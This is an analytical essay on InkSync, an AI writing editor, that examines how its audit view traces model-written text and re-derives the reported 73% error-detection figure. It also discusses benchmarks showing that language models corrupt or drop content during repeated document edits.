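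The students' written reasons also show that rejecting a suggestion doesn't necessarily mean noticing its error. Many of those who rejected the suggestion with the made-up theory did so because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant to it, and 18 gave no other reason. Only 14 mentioned that the theory might be factually wrong. InkSync's prevention rate has the same weakness, because it counts a false edit as prevented whether the participant looked it up and found it was false or just didn't want the added text.

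## Detecting errors: auditing the finished text

Once an author accepts an edit in InkSync, its underline, colors and warning disappear, and the new words look like the rest of the draft. An author who meant to check a claim later has to remember which one it was, and a colleague reading the finished email can't tell which sentences came from the model. Participants in Study 2 accepted more than half of the false edits even with Warn and Verify, leaving many errors in the text. Audit, InkSync's third safeguard, highlights the model's text again so that the author or someone else can check it.

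### Following the model's characters

Laban and colleagues trace the origin of every character, a method they call *provenance tracing*. A list of accepted edits would not be enough for an audit, because authors later delete or rewrite some of the text they accepted.

InkSync attributes the characters that the author types to the author. When the author accepts a suggestion, InkSync marks the inserted characters as the model's and links them to that edit. It saves the document periodically and aligns each new version with the previous one, again using the Levenshtein algorithm, but on characters rather than words. A model character that matches one in the new version keeps its mark, and InkSync records its new position. When someone opens the audit view, InkSync joins neighboring model characters into continuous spans and links each span to the edit it came from.

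Suppose the model adds "Entry is free at dawn." to an email about a park. The author accepts the sentence, then rewrites the second half so that it reads "Entry is free for kids." The cheapest alignment takes seven changes:

| Old text | New text | Changes | Origin after the save |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Entry is free " | "Entry is free " | None | Model |
| "at" | "for" | 2 substitutions, 1 insertion | Author |
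| Space | Space | None | Model |
| "dawn" | "kids" | 4 substitutions | Author |
| "." | "." | None | Model |

Of the 23 characters in the new sentence, 16 are still attributed to the model. One of them is the space between "for" and "kids", which happens to line up with the old space. The audit view would highlight "Entry is free" but not "for kids".

The marking is accurate, but the claim now combines the model's text with the writer's. An auditor who checks only the highlighted half may find that entry is free for somebody and stop there. The suggested searches may not help either, because Verify generates them for an edit and they could still be about dawn, which the email no longer mentions.

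The method can also lose track of where text came from. A Levenshtein alignment keeps characters in order, so if an author cuts a short sentence and pastes it below a long paragraph, the sentence will look like new typing. The chat panel creates a more serious gap. In Study 1, 34% of Chat's replies contained no edits, only text. If an author asks when a museum opens and types the answer into the email, InkSync records the characters as the author's, although the fact came from the model. The auditor then sees an unmarked sentence and has no particular reason to doubt it.

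### What the auditor sees

The audit view shows the latest version of the document and doesn't allow editing. Text from the model has a yellow background if the edit added new information and a grey one if it did not. When the auditor hovers over a highlighted passage, a menu offers the same suggested searches as during editing. The auditor can also label the passage without searching. The background then turns green for "Verified", red for "Incorrect" or orange for "Not Sure". These labels remain visible if the author goes back to editing.

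The color depends on the model's own new-information flag, so new information that the model failed to flag gets no warning during editing and appears in grey during the audit. Participants had to check all the model's text, including the grey, but an auditor in a hurry would probably start with the yellow text and might never get to the rest.

Revision histories like Track Changes show much that a fact-checker doesn't need, such as a sentence that one person added and another removed a day later. InkSync's audit view shows only the model's text that remains in the current version and lets users check each passage. Participants rated it 4.2 out of 5 for helping them keep track of what needed checking and 4.0 for ease of use.

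### Task 3 and the 73% figure

In the last task of Study 2, each participant had five minutes to audit an email edited in Task 1 or Task 2, presumably by another participant. The team chose emails that contained at least five of the model's edits, some true and some false, so that there would be errors to find. Participants had to label every passage from the model. The team recorded any passages left unlabeled when time ran out as "Not Enough Time".

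The *detection rate* is the share of false edits in the audited email that the auditor marked "Incorrect". False edits that the auditor labeled "Not Sure" or never reached count as missed.

Emails could be edited with or without Warn and Verify, and then audited or not, which gives four combinations. For each, the team calculated the share of false edits that either the author kept out or the auditor marked.

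| | No audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited without Warn and Verify | 23.4% | about 63% (estimate) |
| Edited with Warn and Verify | 43.5% | 73% |

Without an audit, the share equals the prevention rate from the editing task. With both safeguards, it is 73%, about three times the rate with neither.

The preprint's introduction credits the 73% to the audit, stating that the auditing stage can help identify "up to 73% of inaccurate edits". But the figure includes the false edits that authors had already rejected. Let p be the prevention rate and d the share of the remaining false edits that the auditor marks. Then

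total = p + (1 − p) × d.

With p = 0.435 and a total of 0.73, d is 0.295/0.565, so auditors caught about 52% of the errors that reached them. If they had caught 73% of those errors, the total would have been about 85%. Applying the same 52% to emails that were audited but edited without support gives an estimate of 0.234 + 0.766 × 0.52, or about 63%.

This calculation assumes that the participants who wrote the audited emails rejected false edits at the same rate as everyone else in Task 2. That is doubtful, because the team chose only emails with at least five edits from the model. In Task 2, participants accepted 1.7 false edits on average and received 3.1 accurate ones, so even if they accepted every accurate edit, the average email contained at most 4.8 edits from the model, which is below the minimum. The sum for Task 1 is also 4.8. The participants whose emails were audited must therefore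 have asked for more suggestions than most people or accepted them more readily. If they were less careful and rejected only 30% of false edits, for example, the auditors' share would rise to about 61%.

An audit that catches half of the errors is about as good as other kinds of human checking. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), Panko's review of research on human error, people working alone find 40% to 60% of the errors when inspecting software, and people inspecting spreadsheets find 50% to 60% of the errors that researchers planted. Those inspectors checked every line or formula. InkSync's auditors had an easier search because the editor highlighted the model's text, but they had only five minutes, and Panko notes that rushed software inspections find fewer errors. Groups of software inspectors find 70% to 80%, so a second auditor might help with emails too.

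### How much the audit result supports

Laban and colleagues report that the audit's contribution is statistically significant (p < 0.01) and that 17 participants were enough to show it, compared with 28 for Warn and Verify. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an audit can only raise an email's total. The team adds the errors that the auditor marks to those that the author had already kept out, so even an auditor who marks a few passages at random will raise it.

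The team doesn't report false alarms, so its results don't show that auditors could tell true edits from false ones. An auditor who marked every passage "Incorrect" would have a detection rate of 100%, and one who flipped a coin would average 50%, close to the estimate of 52%. Participants probably weren't guessing, since nearly all their checks involved opening a suggested search. But they had just spent two tasks with a model that was wrong half the time, which might have led them to mark doubtful passages as false. In a real office, someone has to investigate each false alarm or cut a good recommendation.

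The 73% also includes both false edits that the author rejects, which never enter the email, and those that the auditor marks, which remain in it on a red background. With both safeguards, the author and auditor would both miss about 0.8 of the 3.1 false edits per email, compared with 2.3 accepted false edits when people had neither safeguard. This large improvement depends on someone correcting everything in red without introducing a new error. Study 2 ended once the auditor had labeled the errors, so nobody knows how often that would happen. If nobody acted on the labels, the customer would still receive all 1.7 errors per email that the author had accepted.

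A five-minute audit also seems too short for the 12 or so checks per person that the reported total implies. A typical email would not have given an auditor 12 things to check either, because the model proposed only about six edits per editing session. Perhaps when authors typed in the middle of an accepted edit, the audit view split it into several spans and auditors checked each one separately. This mismatch casts doubt on the timing figures more than on the 73%. Lack of time could still explain some of the missed errors, and it would help to know how many passages were labeled "Not Enough Time".

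### Errors that leave no text behind

Audit's basic weakness is that it can only highlight text still in the document. When an edit shortens "all meals except lunch" to "all meals", Audit cannot show that two words are missing. At most, it might highlight "all meals" in grey. A revision history, the older tool, is better in this case because it would show the missing words struck through.

Study 2 doesn't measure how much this matters, because the team planted errors by having the model propose false information, not remove true information. But InkSync could probably fix the problem with few additions. Each edit includes the original passage, so the audit view could mark where the model removed words and show them when the auditor hovers there.

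Omissions are a known problem in AI medical scribes, which write a clinical note from a consultation. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three such scribes, found that omissions made up 23.1% of confirmed errors (143 of 618), compared with 54% to 86% of all errors in the earlier audits it cites. The lower figure appears to reflect how the audit checked suspected errors, since its review panel confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Some of the rejected omissions may have been details that didn't belong in the note. Still, the share of omissions an audit finds depends on its method, and a method that starts from the finished text is likely to find very few.

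*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured what models lose or damage when they edit a document many times. It introduced DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 kinds of professional document, from recipes to crystallography files. Every task pairs an editing instruction with a second one that reverses it. In one task, the model splits a nonprofit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference in content is damage. The benchmark scores each kind of document with a separate program. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms has no effect.

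The team ran 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions. On average, the models lost or corrupted half of the content. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, still damaged about 25%. Performance varied by document type, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python code almost without loss.

Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the leading models mainly corrupted it, leaving it in place but making it wrong. That is somewhat encouraging for an audit like InkSync's, because wrong text is still there to highlight. But the team counted the items in a document before and after each round trip and treated only a drop in the count as deletion. If a model removed one ingredient and invented another, the loss would count as corruption, so the true share of deletions could be higher.

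The damage also came in bursts, with about 80% of it occurring in round trips that lowered a document's score by at least 10 points out of 100. For GPT-5.4, 14% of runs had such a failure in the first round trip, and 55% had at least one by the tenth. A person who checked the first result, found no damage and stopped checking would often miss a later failure.

These figures don't translate directly into error rates for InkSync. In the main experiment, the models returned whole files and could change anything in them, and no human reviewed the work between steps. In InkSync, a model can delete only text that it quotes in an edit, and the author sees the deletion struck out in red before accepting it. The author can therefore catch a wrong deletion during editing, but the audit doesn't provide a second check.

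Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and says commercial systems can reduce the damage with extra checks and specialized tools. That is plausible, but the note doesn't measure how much these help. In the benchmark, giving GPT-5.4 basic tools for running code and handling files lowered its final score from 71.5 to 68.3.

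Progress in the models may matter more. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, and GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5% 16 months later. Newer models have come out since the benchmark appeared in April 2026, so 25% is probably too high an estimate for the best models now.
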